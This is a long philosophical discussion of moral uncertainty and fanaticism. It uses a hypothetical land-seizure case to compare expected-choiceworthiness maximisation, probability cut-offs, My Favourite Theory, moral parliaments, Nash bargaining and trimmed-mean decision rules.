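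The officials also have to decide which constraints to put in the rule. Including every right against coercion may leave them unable to govern, but if they include only the right not to be killed, they can still consider driving the million people off their land without killing them. Suppose the rights theory counts each eviction as ten times as bad as a death the officials allow. The evictions would then be as bad as allowing ten million deaths, and a credence in welfarism of about one in 100,000 would be enough to justify them.

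## Ignoring very small credences

It seems excessive to evict a million people because of a credence of one in 100,000. The officials could try to rule this out by ignoring every moral theory in which their credence is below a chosen cut-off and applying MEC to the rest.

The idea comes from decision theory, where people have long proposed ignoring very small probabilities of ordinary facts. Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000 in 1777, and Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 in 1785, as Barrett (2024) notes in *In Defence of Moderation*. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the proposal, with Monton setting the cut-off at one in two quadrillion.

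A standard test case is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The game saves two lives if this takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds one life to the expected total, which is infinite as a result. Someone who maximises expected lives saved should prefer the game to saving any finite number of lives for certain. With Monton's cut-off, only about the first fifty flips count, so the game is worth about fifty lives.

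*In defence of fanaticism* explains that Smith would let us ignore small probabilities because nobody can work out probabilities with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening. Smith thinks a rule for real people must allow a margin of error, so we may also ignore outcomes whose chance is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may presumably ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

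Monton appeals to the shortness of life: maximising expected value works well on average over a long enough run of similar choices, but nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But countless people make moral choices, and if they all take long shots, some will succeed.

This reply works for research projects but not for moral theories. If a thousand governments each fund a different experiment, a few may succeed, but if they each seize land because welfarism might be true, they are either all right or all wrong. Monton's argument is therefore harder to answer when the doubt is moral. But it doesn't support a low cut-off in particular, because moral risks don't average out over many cases at a credence of 40 per cent either.

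### What a cut-off changes in the land case

Suppose the officials ignore any theory in which their credence is below one in a million. On the original figures, this makes no difference. The break-even credence is 1/1001, so officials with a credence below one in a million would leave the people alone under MEC anyway. A cut-off can change the verdict only when the break-even credence is lower than the cut-off, which requires a very large V:

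| Cut-off | V above which it can make a difference |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | about 10¹³ |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in a million | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in two quadrillion (Monton) | about 2 × 10²⁴ |

Even then, a cut-off helps only if the officials' credence in welfarism is below it but above the break-even credence. If V is 10¹⁸, a cut-off of one in a million protects the people from officials whose credence is between one in a billion and one in a million. It does not restrain officials with a credence of 1 per cent, whatever V is.

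Few people who have studied the arguments for welfarism could honestly put its probability below one in a million, so ignoring credences that small would rarely stop welfarism from overriding rights. A cut-off of 2 per cent would make officials with a credence of 1 per cent disregard welfarism, but we don't ignore a 2 per cent chance of disaster in other decisions. Wilkinson cites research in which many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and calls this sort of thinking foolish.

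The version of the rule that Smith seems to favour would not help. According to Wilkinson, Smith lets the cut-off vary, and when there are finitely many possible outcomes, it can be lower than the probability of the least likely one. Officials choosing between two theories would then never ignore either.

### Counting theories

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how the officials count theories. Welfarism comes in many variants, which may differ only in the exact weight they give to pleasure and knowledge. Suppose the officials have a credence of 5 per cent in welfarism and divide it equally among 100,000 variants. Their credence in each is one in two million, so with a cut-off of one in a million, they ignore every variant and leave the people alone. If they hold the same beliefs but count welfarism as a single theory, they have to seize the land.

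Theories of rights are just as easy to divide. The threshold for killing might be 1,000 lives, or 1,001, and there are many views about what counts as killing. If the officials split their remaining 95 per cent among a million such variants but counted welfarism as one theory, they would ignore every theory of rights. They would then kill a million people for a net gain of one unit of welfare, which MEC without a cut-off would never recommend at those credences. If they divided welfarism finely enough too, they would ignore every theory.

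The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty describes a similar problem for people who follow the theory they find most likely. The most natural way to count theories treats two views as different if they could ever imply different actions. By that standard, almost everyone's credence is spread over a vast number of theories.

Tail discounting, a more careful version of the rule, avoids this problem. We consider the chance that an option turns out at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given amount, rather than considering each outcome separately. If that chance is below the cut-off, we set aside values that extreme. However many variants of welfarism the officials distinguish, they think there is a 5 per cent chance that Seize is worth a trillion units or more. They can't set that aside, so they should seize the land, and the people lose the protection that the counting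 problem accidentally gave them.

Tail discounting does make the expected choiceworthiness of Seize finite. It was undefined because the series of amplifications was endless, with each twice as large and half as likely as the one before. If the officials have a credence of 1 per cent in welfarism and ignore credences below one in a million, only the first 14 amplifications of welfarism and the first 20 of the rights theory count. But the sum still favours Seize by about 120 billion units.

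### Free pennies, money pumps and long runs

Yoaav Isaacs objected that ignoring small probabilities can violate dominance, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another whatever happens, and might be better, we should choose it. Suppose two railway routes are equally good, except that one has a one-in-two-million chance of causing an explosion that kills everyone in the territory. Officials who ignore this chance have no reason to choose the safer route. They could use expected value to break ties, as in Barrett's version of tail discounting, but they would still choose the dangerous route if it were a dollar cheaper. Baker reports a similar objection from Isaacs, in which someone who ignores tiny chances treats a lottery with a near-certain penny and a tiny chance of doom as a free penny.

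Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can also lose money for certain. Barrett illustrates this with two boxes and, to keep the numbers simple, an unrealistically high cut-off of 5 per cent:

| Box | Winning boxes, good luck (5%) | Winning boxes, bad luck (5%) | Losing boxes (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Someone who could have Risky for nothing ignores its 5 per cent chance of a million dollars, so she values Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, and pays a fee to take Safe instead. She then finds out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has an even chance of containing a million dollars, which is too likely to ignore. If they are losers, Risky contains $20 and Safe only $10. Either way, she pays a second fee to swap Safe for Risky.

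Learning more about ethics can change the officials' verdict just as abruptly. Suppose V is 10¹⁸ and they ignore welfarism because their credence in it is one in two million. A new argument then triples that credence. They can no longer ignore welfarism, so under MEC they should kill everyone on the land, even though they are still more than 99.999 per cent sure that the people have a right not to be killed.

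Pietro Cibinel argued that people who ignore probabilities below a cut-off face a dilemma. Either they still let tiny probabilities decide their choices, or their preferences are cyclic. Barrett gives an example of each. In the first, a charity can save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has one chance in 10¹⁸ of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But suppose there is also a separate 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever anyone does. The total chance of an outcome that good is then well above the cut-off, so the project's extra chance counts in full. That extra chance is worth a billion lives in expectation, so tail discounting now favours the project.

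We could avoid this by applying the cut-off only to the difference that a choice makes, as Barrett prefers, but this leads to the other half of the dilemma. Someone who is sure to get a million dollars gives up a 5 per cent chance of it for a certain $50, because she ignores a loss that unlikely. She then gives up another 5 per cent for another $50. She is now 10 per cent less likely to get the million than when she started, which is too much to ignore, so she pays to go back.

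Small probabilities also add up. If the officials approve 100,000 projects and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of killing the whole population, there is almost a 5 per cent chance that one of them will. If the officials ignore the risk from each project, they also ignore this combined risk.

Credence in a moral theory doesn't build up in the same way, because welfarism is no more likely to be true after the officials have ignored it 100,000 times. A believer in rights could therefore ignore moral theories below some level of credence but count every risk of killing people, however small. This would also deal with the railway and penny cases. She would have to explain why the two kinds of uncertainty need different rules.

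### Ignoring theories we know to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory replaces the numerical cut-off with knowledge. It lets a person ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if she has some credence in it. She can refuse to give Pascal's mugger her wallet because she knows he doesn't have godlike powers.

Baker argues that this does not prevent swamping, because we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. It would be overconfident to claim to know that Kant and Anscombe were wrong about absolute constraints. It would also be overconfident to claim to know that longtermism is false. Longtermism is the view that many of our choices have enormous stakes because they affect countless future people, and it arguably follows from a form of welfarism that Baker assumes nobody knows to be false.

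His third example is an amplified theory. The usual criteria for choosing between theories can't rule it out, because it matches the original theory in verdicts, reasons and simplicity. The mugger's story, by contrast, does much worse on those criteria than the obvious alternative, that the mugger is lying.

Baker adds an argument based on Timothy Williamson's account of knowledge. Suppose there are exactly fifty people in a hall, and someone judges at a glance that there are at least fifty. She doesn't know this, because she could easily have made the same judgement if there had been forty-nine. Suppose also that a theory becomes fanatical when its stakes are a million times larger. Someone who rejects that amplification as fanatical could easily have rejected a slightly smaller one, which is not fanatical and might be true, so she doesn't know that the one she rejected is false. The argument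 covers only amplifications close to the boundary. We might still know that far larger ones are false, just as the woman can tell at a glance that there aren't a million people in the hall.

A believer in rights could reply that she knows it is wrong to kill a million people for their land, and is surer of this than of any premise in the case for welfarism. If so, she can ignore welfarism in the land case, however large V is. No numerical cut-off works as well. But nobody can know something false, so if welfarism is true, she doesn't know that the killing is wrong, however sure she feels. An official with a credence of 1 per cent in welfarism might not claim to know that the killing is wrong, so the rule mainly restrains officials who think the question is already settled.

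### The case for accepting fanaticism

We could accept fanaticism instead of looking for a better cut-off. Wilkinson defends it with a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other would fund research into positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that this donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that anyone who funds the research will almost certainly let someone die for nothing, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

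Suppose we deny fanaticism and hold that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. Then it should never be better than saving one for certain either. If some huge number of lives at that chance were better than saving one, a thousand times that number should be better than saving 1,000, since we have only multiplied the number of lives in both options by a thousand. By the same reasoning, no number of lives at that chance should be better than even the smallest certain benefit. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

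Barrett thinks we can accept a break of this kind if the cut-off is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet some piles clearly aren't heaps. Similarly, some probabilities are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, even if no exact number divides them. A vague cut-off doesn't help the people on the land, because a credence of 1 per cent clearly isn't negligible.

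Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns events that nobody can affect. A simplified version in Barrett's paper uses a chance of 20 per cent to stand in for a tiny one. The figures are numbers of lives, and the columns are five equally likely possibilities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaffected lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
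| Long shot plus unaffected lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus unaffected lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose we think the long shot is no better than the sure thing when we count only the lives they affect. Once we include the unaffected lives, the long shot gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 lives, and the sure thing gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot is then plainly better. So anyone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her choice of charity depend on her uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt. She may even have to prefer the long shot until historians do the research, while knowing that she would stop preferring it whatever they discovered.

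Fanatics have a similar problem. Jeffrey Russell showed this with two gambles that depend on the same pointer and coin. Leftie saves two lives if the pointer lands on the left and 4, 8, 16 or more, as in the St. Petersburg game, if it lands on the right. Rightie does the reverse. Both give the same chances of the same results, so they should be equally good. But suppose we add a copy of Leftie to each. Two copies of Leftie save 4, 8, 16 and so on, while Rightie and Leftie together save 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities. The second combination is better, although we added the same gamble to both. Barrett concludes that this kind of dependence on background events gives us no reason to prefer fanaticism.

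The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out a separate argument for fanaticism, which generalises the earlier case in which a ceiling on value left 1,000 people with worse prospects. It relies on ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. By this principle, the long shot of helping all 1,000 people is better than certain help for one of them, although it will almost certainly help nobody. With a larger population, the chance of success could be as low as we like. The argument also assumes that betterness is transitive and that choosing the beneficiary at random doesn't change the value of helping. The argument proves less than full fanaticism, since someone who maximises expected average welfare could accept it if there is a limit to how well or badly each person's life can go.

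Someone who believes in rights could accept the long shot and still reject Seize. The long shot is better because everyone it affects has reason to prefer it for her own sake, but the people on the land have no such reason to prefer Seize. Wilkinson's arguments are limited in a similar way, because he assumes the total view and asks only which gambles are better if it is true. We would still need premise 1 in order to apply the same reasoning to credences in rival moral theories.

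### The case against it, and what each side means for rights

Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue against fanaticism using gambles such as the St. Petersburg game, which a fanatic must value more than any amount it could yield. Barrett explains how this makes a fanatic lose money. She holds a ticket for a game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on, and pays a small fee to swap it for a ticket to a separate game that pays a dollar more at each stage. She then learns that the second game has paid, say, $17. Since she values the first game more than any finite sum, she will pay any finite price to get her old ticket back, and would have done so whatever the second game had paid. Barrett considers this worse than the losses that a cut-off can cause, because there is no limit to what she will pay. He concludes that since neither side can be fully consistent, we should follow common sense and reject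 fanaticism.

Wilkinson distrusts common sense about tiny probabilities, citing evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on one with a rate of one in a million. This is a good reason to be wary of such intuitions, but it does little to undermine the intuition that officials who are 99 per cent sure of people's rights shouldn't kill them, because that case doesn't involve a tiny probability.

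Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his working paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he considers the view that a large enough certain improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from one outcome to another, however much better the second outcome is. This view can lead to a cycle. Suppose someone is certain to get a wonderful future and makes a million trades. Each trade improves every outcome a little but moves one millionth of the probability from the wonderful future to a terrible one. Each trade seems worth making, but together they make the terrible future certain. If that future is bad enough, the improvements don't make up for it, and she would be better off with what she had at the start.

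Tarsney suggests that a person's preferences between safe options and extreme long shots may be incomplete, a view he calls permissivism. He doesn't conclude that fanaticism is true. If we extended permissivism to moral theories, officials with a very small credence in welfarism might be free either to take the land or to leave it. The people would then depend on the officials' goodwill, which would protect them much less than a right would.

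If the officials accepted fanaticism, the people would have no guaranteed protection from even the smallest credence. But this wouldn't necessarily favour welfarism, since the theory with the largest stakes for its probability would decide the verdict, and that theory might forbid killing. Baker thinks people who accepted fanaticism about moral theories would have to prioritise studying theories with ever higher stakes, which would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

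If Barrett is right, officials could ignore such theories when their credence in them is negligible. But both versions of his view discussed here otherwise maximise expected value. If the officials applied either version to moral theories, a 1 per cent credence in welfarism would still be enough for them to seize the land.

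## Decision rules that do not maximise an expectation

Officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism could avoid this result by rejecting premise 1. Several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty do not add up credence times choiceworthiness, so under those rules a huge V cannot make up for a low credence in the same way.

### Following the likeliest theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that a person should act on the moral theory in which she has the most credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. Gustafsson points out that many people already do something like this when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by the theory they have picked.

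If only Keep and Seize are available, officials who are 99 per cent sure of the rights theory leave the people alone, whatever V is. If Share is available too, the rule oddly permits either Keep or Share, because they are equally good on the rights theory. The officials may therefore leave the unclaimed territory empty and forgo 999.9 billion units of welfare, although sharing would wrong nobody. The obvious remedy is to break ties with the next most likely theory, in which case the officials choose Share.

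The people lose this protection once welfarism becomes the most likely single theory, which can happen even when the officials have most of their credence in theories of rights. Suppose they have 40 per cent credence in welfarism and split the other 60 per cent equally among three theories of rights, with thresholds of 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 lives. All three forbid Seize, but each has only 20 per cent, so the officials must follow welfarism and kill the people.

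Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as different unless the person is certain that they will never disagree about a choice she faces. This makes things worse for the people on the land, since no government can be certain that it will never face a choice that depends on the exact threshold. William MacAskill raised a similar objection about someone who is nearly sure of prioritarianism but unsure exactly how much more the worse off matter. Gustafsson replied that an arbitrary element, such as an exact weighting, is a drawback in a moral theory, so a rule may be right to disfavour such theories. That is hard to accept here, because a million people would lose their protection on the grounds that nobody can say exactly how many lives would justify a killing.

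Under My Favourite Option, the officials choose the option that is most likely to be right, which avoids the counting problem. They have 60 per cent credence that Seize is wrong, so they choose Keep. But this rule can lead to cyclic choices, and like My Favourite Theory, it ignores how much is at stake.

Gustafsson also mentions a compromise, proposed by Tarsney, that combines the theories whose content allows a comparison and then follows the most plausible group. This would not help the people, because welfarism and the rights theory both value saving a life and so belong in the same group, where welfarism could still swamp the rights theory.

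### Gustafsson's retraction

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory because of what it prescribes over a series of choices. In his example, someone has a credence of one half in each of two theories and knows that she is about to read a new argument for one of them. The argument will raise her credence in that theory to, say, 60 per cent, and which choice she then faces depends on which theory it supports:

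| If the argument supports | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory prescribes Up in both cases. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of always going up is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The same figures hold if theory 2 is true, so she follows a plan that she knows has a lower expected value whichever theory is true.

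Officials could easily end up in this position. Suppose that if they come to favour welfarism, they will have to decide whether to kill some people for a small gain in welfare, and if they come to favour the rights theory, whether to commit a petty theft for an enormous gain. Under My Favourite Theory, they would commit the killings and refuse the theft. Both theories could easily favour the opposite plan, which is to refuse the killings and commit the theft.

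They could avoid this by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that they would then have to ignore the new argument, and that nothing makes the earlier moment special. He thinks the problem affects every rule that doesn't compare stakes. When two theories disagree about a choice between two options, such a rule can use only the credences, so it has to favour the likelier theory. MEC passes his test, but only by comparing stakes, and those comparisons allowed welfarism to swamp the rights theory.

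### Following the true theory

Externalists about moral uncertainty reject premise 1 more radically. They hold that doubts about the facts may change what a person ought to do, but doubts about morality do not. Baker's hard externalism about decision theory makes the same claim about decision rules. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) count Harman, Weatherson and Hedden as externalists about moral uncertainty.

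This removes swamping completely. If the rights theory is true, the officials ought to leave the people alone, however large V is and however much credence they have in welfarism. The view also fits a common reaction to atrocities. If an official kills a million people after carefully weighing the theories, and the people did have a right to live, it seems wrong to say she did what she should have.

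Officials who don't know which theory is true cannot act on this advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty explains the problem with Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint but not quite cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. She therefore can't follow the advice to prescribe whichever drug is in fact best. She ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best one.

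An externalist can agree about Jill, since her doubt is factual. But the officials would face a similar moral case if they could share the territory only by moving a few families a short distance against their will, which is a minor wrong on the rights theory. Sharing is then slightly wrong on both theories, while Keep is an enormous loss on welfarism and Seize is an enormous wrong on the rights theory. Sharing looks like drug A in Jill's case, but on the externalist view the officials ought not to choose it, because Seize is better if welfarism is true and Keep is better if the rights theory is true.

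In practice, conscientious officials who accepted externalism would probably act on their best guess about which theory is true. The people would then be about as safe as under My Favourite Theory.

### A parliament of theories

In a 2009 post, Nick Bostrom suggested a rule that gives every theory some influence without multiplying its stakes by its probability. He offered it as a metaphor, comparing moral uncertainty to a parliament (Bostrom 2009). Newberry and Ord (2021) give the fullest version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A person imagines delegates who represent each theory in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and she does what they decide.

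Newberry and Ord suggest that delegates should negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain, since a small minority might win. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an improbable lottery result. Real politicians would soon realise that there is no lottery, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

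Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, 30 per cent that pigs matter but clams don't, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

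If the officials have a 1 per cent credence in welfarism and can choose only Keep or Seize, the delegates have nothing to negotiate. Keep wins by 99 votes to 1 and the people are safe, but they would die if welfarism had 51 delegates.

Share, the officials' version of Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, gives the delegates something to agree on. Suppose 80 delegates represent welfarism and 20 represent the rights theory. Without a deal, the delegates expect an 80 per cent chance of Seize and a 20 per cent chance of Keep:

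| Result of the negotiation | Expected value on welfarism | Expected value on rights theory |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 800 billion | −800 million |
| All delegates vote for Share | 999.9 billion | 0 |

Both groups do better by voting for Share, so the people keep their land even though the officials are 80 per cent sure of welfarism. But this assumes that the rights delegates would vote for Keep if the talks failed. If the welfarist delegates expected them to vote for Share anyway, the welfarists would have no reason to switch their own votes from Seize, which would win by 80 votes to 20.

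*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant in which each theory's representatives get a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. If the people's land is a ten-thousandth of the total resources, a credence of 0.01 per cent in the rights theory would secure a share large enough to cover it. If the land were a tenth of the total, the credence would have to be 10 per cent. A believer in rights would object that the land belongs to the people who live there, so the officials have no right to include it in the resources being divided.

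Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament can make cyclic choices, and they think this is almost unavoidable if it is to avoid fanaticism. If it makes decisions one at a time, it may also choose a series of actions that every delegate would have rejected as a whole. It could avoid this by settling all of a person's future choices at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

### Bargaining over the land

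Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, which represents what each side gets if the talks fail. An option is acceptable only if it is at least as good as this on every theory. Among the acceptable options, including lotteries between them, the officials choose the one with the highest product of gains. If p is their credence in welfarism, the product is:

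(gain on welfarism)ᵖ × (gain on rights theory)¹⁻ᵖ

The formula needs no common unit, because multiplying all the welfarist gains by a thousand multiplies every product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing welfarism into identical copies doesn't change the ranking either.

Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory the score of its worst available option, which is 0 for welfarism and −10⁹ for the rights theory. We can measure gains as fractions of the largest possible gain. If Keep and Seize are the only options, a lottery with a chance q of Seize has the product qᵖ × (1 − q)¹⁻ᵖ, which is highest when q equals p. So officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism should give Seize a 1 per cent chance, whatever V is. That lottery would kill 10,000 people on average. If the officials refuse to use lotteries, both options have a product of zero, because each is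 the worst option on one of the theories, and the formula cannot decide between them.

Adding Share changes the result. With a credence of one half in each theory, the products are:

| Option | Gain on welfarism | Gain on rights theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seize | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of Keep or Seize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.99995 |

Share is the best option until the officials' credence in welfarism passes 99.99 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining tends to favour such compromises. In one of their examples, two options each score 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and a third scores 0.7 on both. The third wins at any credence in either theory between 30 and 70 per cent.

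But nothing in the officials' situation fixes the disagreement point. The theories are not really negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including doing nothing, and do not find any of them uniquely compelling. For officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism, the choice between them can decide everything:

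| Disagreement point | Keep and Seize available | Share also available |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst option | 1% chance of Seize | Share |
| Each theory's worst option, leaving out dominated ones | 1% chance of Seize | 1% chance of Seize, otherwise Share |
| Doing nothing, which means Keep | Keep | Share, after a tie-break |
| Doing nothing, when the seizure is already under way | Seize | Seize |

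An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Share dominates Keep, so in the second row Share is the worst remaining option on welfarism. Share then counts as no gain for welfarism, and the bargain includes a small chance of killing everyone. If Keep were even one unit better than Share on the rights theory, Share would no longer dominate it, and the officials should choose Share with certainty.

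The last two rows give one side a veto. If doing nothing means Keep, the officials may choose Seize only if they are certain of welfarism. If soldiers already have orders to take the land, any change makes things worse according to welfarism, so officials who are 99.99 per cent sure of the rights theory still may not call the soldiers off.

The result also depends on how the officials divide up their decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she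 should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. Share also combines two decisions, since it gives the new beings the unclaimed territory and leaves the people their land. Officials who settled the first and then bargained over the second alone would give Seize a 1 per cent chance.

### How an unlikely theory can win the bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than MEC but is "not completely immune". They show that an unlikely theory can determine the choice when the disagreement point is far worse than either option according to the likelier theory, but only slightly worse according to the unlikely one. Similarly, someone in a real negotiation is in a weak position if they have much more to lose from a breakdown than the other side.

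In the choice between Keep and Seize, let L be the amount by which the disagreement point is worse than Seize on the rights theory, and suppose it is exactly as good as Keep on welfarism. Their condition for choosing Seize outright then becomes:

p / (1 − p) > D / L

Suppose the disagreement point is an option like Replace, which is as bad as killing a trillion people and scores −10¹⁵ on the rights theory and 0 on welfarism. Then D is 10⁹ and L is almost 10¹⁵, so bargaining recommends killing the people for certain at any credence in welfarism above one in a million. The break-even credence under MEC was one in 1,001, so on these assumptions bargaining is about a thousand times more fanatical than MEC, the rule it was meant to improve on.

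This could happen if Replace were available and the disagreement point used each theory's worst option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out dominated options, which would exclude Replace. In the land case, however, leaving out dominated options also turned Share into a 1 per cent chance of Seize. They say it is unclear whether their condition for fanaticism holds in the real cases that worry people, partly because the answer depends on how we choose the disagreement point.

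Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to the kind of caution that bargaining produces. Suppose James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to split his donation between them. The bargaining rule can support this even if each extra dollar does as much good as the last, but it treats a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good. Few people who want to split their donations would agree. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged at least one version of MEC superior to bargaining. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open whether bargaining is better than a version of MEC that normalises the theories' stakes.

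### Trimming the extreme scores

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rules for artificial agents that act for people with different moral views. In its model, credence in a theory can represent how widely a society supports that theory. The paper assumes that all theories already share a common scale, so it is trying to solve swamping, not incomparability.

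The trimmed mean works like MEC except that it drops extreme scores. For each option, the agent ranks the theories by the scores they give it, then removes theories from each end, stopping before the credence removed exceeds a set amount, such as 10 per cent. The agent then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. The highest median is the limiting case, which uses only the middle score, the one with no more than half the credence on either side.

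Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people may be in the left-hand room, with a 50 per cent chance that they have already escaped. The robot has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left, and 1 per cent in a deontological theory that favours the person it can see:

| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | MEC | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
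|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1.98 | −2 |

Under MEC, the unlikely theory sends the robot to the right. Both new rules send it to the left.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, it is possible to add theories that have no more than that much credence in total but determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however low, that the trimmed mean is fanatical only at levels above the amount it trims, and that the highest median is never fanatical below one half.

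In the land case, a 10 per cent trim protects the people if the officials' credence in welfarism is 10 per cent or less. At 11 per cent, the trim no longer removes welfarism, so its full trillion units count and, under this rule, the officials should choose Seize. Choosing the option with the highest median protects the people for credences in welfarism up to one half.

Neither rule gives officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism a reason to choose Share over Keep. Both rules remove extreme scores, including the trillion units that Seize would produce and the 999.9 billion that Share would produce without harming anyone. Keep and Share therefore tie at zero.

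The rules also depend on each theory's zero point. Adding 50 to every score on one theory doesn't affect the choice under MEC, but under these rules it can change which scores are extreme and so which option is chosen. Officials with credence in three or more theories would therefore need to know how good Keep is on each theory, as well as how much better or worse the alternatives are.

### Less sensitivity to stakes

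Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that, under the median rule, a theory with more than half the credence decides every choice, however much is at stake according to the other theories. My Favourite Theory has a similar defect, as do parliamentary and bargaining approaches when there are only two options and no room for compromise.

Gustafsson's original defence was that we cannot call one theory's stakes higher than another's unless we can compare the two. This defence does not apply to the land case, where both theories use the same unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer a partial substitute. A choice can matter more than usual by a theory's own standards, and bargaining takes this into account when it covers several issues at once. Jenny's bargain did so by following the common-sense theory on the killing and utilitarianism on the money.

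Large stakes don't always favour welfarism, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it arguably appropriate for someone almost certain of consequentialism to refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she has some lingering credence in a constraint. Normalisation went wrong when officials with 51 per cent credence in welfarism could kill the million people for a net gain of a single unit of welfare. In the same case, most of the rules that restrained officials who were nearly sure of the rights theory also do much worse than MEC:

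| Rule, with Keep and Seize available | 1% credence in welfarism, V = 10¹⁸ | 51% credence in welfarism, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Seize | Keep |
| My Favourite Theory | Keep | Seize |
| Moral parliament | Keep | Seize |
| Nash bargaining, from each theory's worst option | 1% chance of Seize | 51% chance of Seize |
| 10% trimmed mean | Keep | Keep |
| Highest median | Keep | Seize |

The trimmed mean gets both cases right because it ignores stakes only when a theory has little credence. But with a 10 per cent trim, it would fail to protect the people if the officials had an 11 per cent credence in welfarism and V were 10¹², although the officials would still be 89 per cent sure that killing them was a terrible wrong. Trimming more would protect them, but it would also make it easier to justify killing a million people for one unit of welfare. With a 10 per cent trim, officials may do this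 once their credence in the rights theory falls to 10 per cent, and with a 40 per cent trim, once it falls to 40 per cent.
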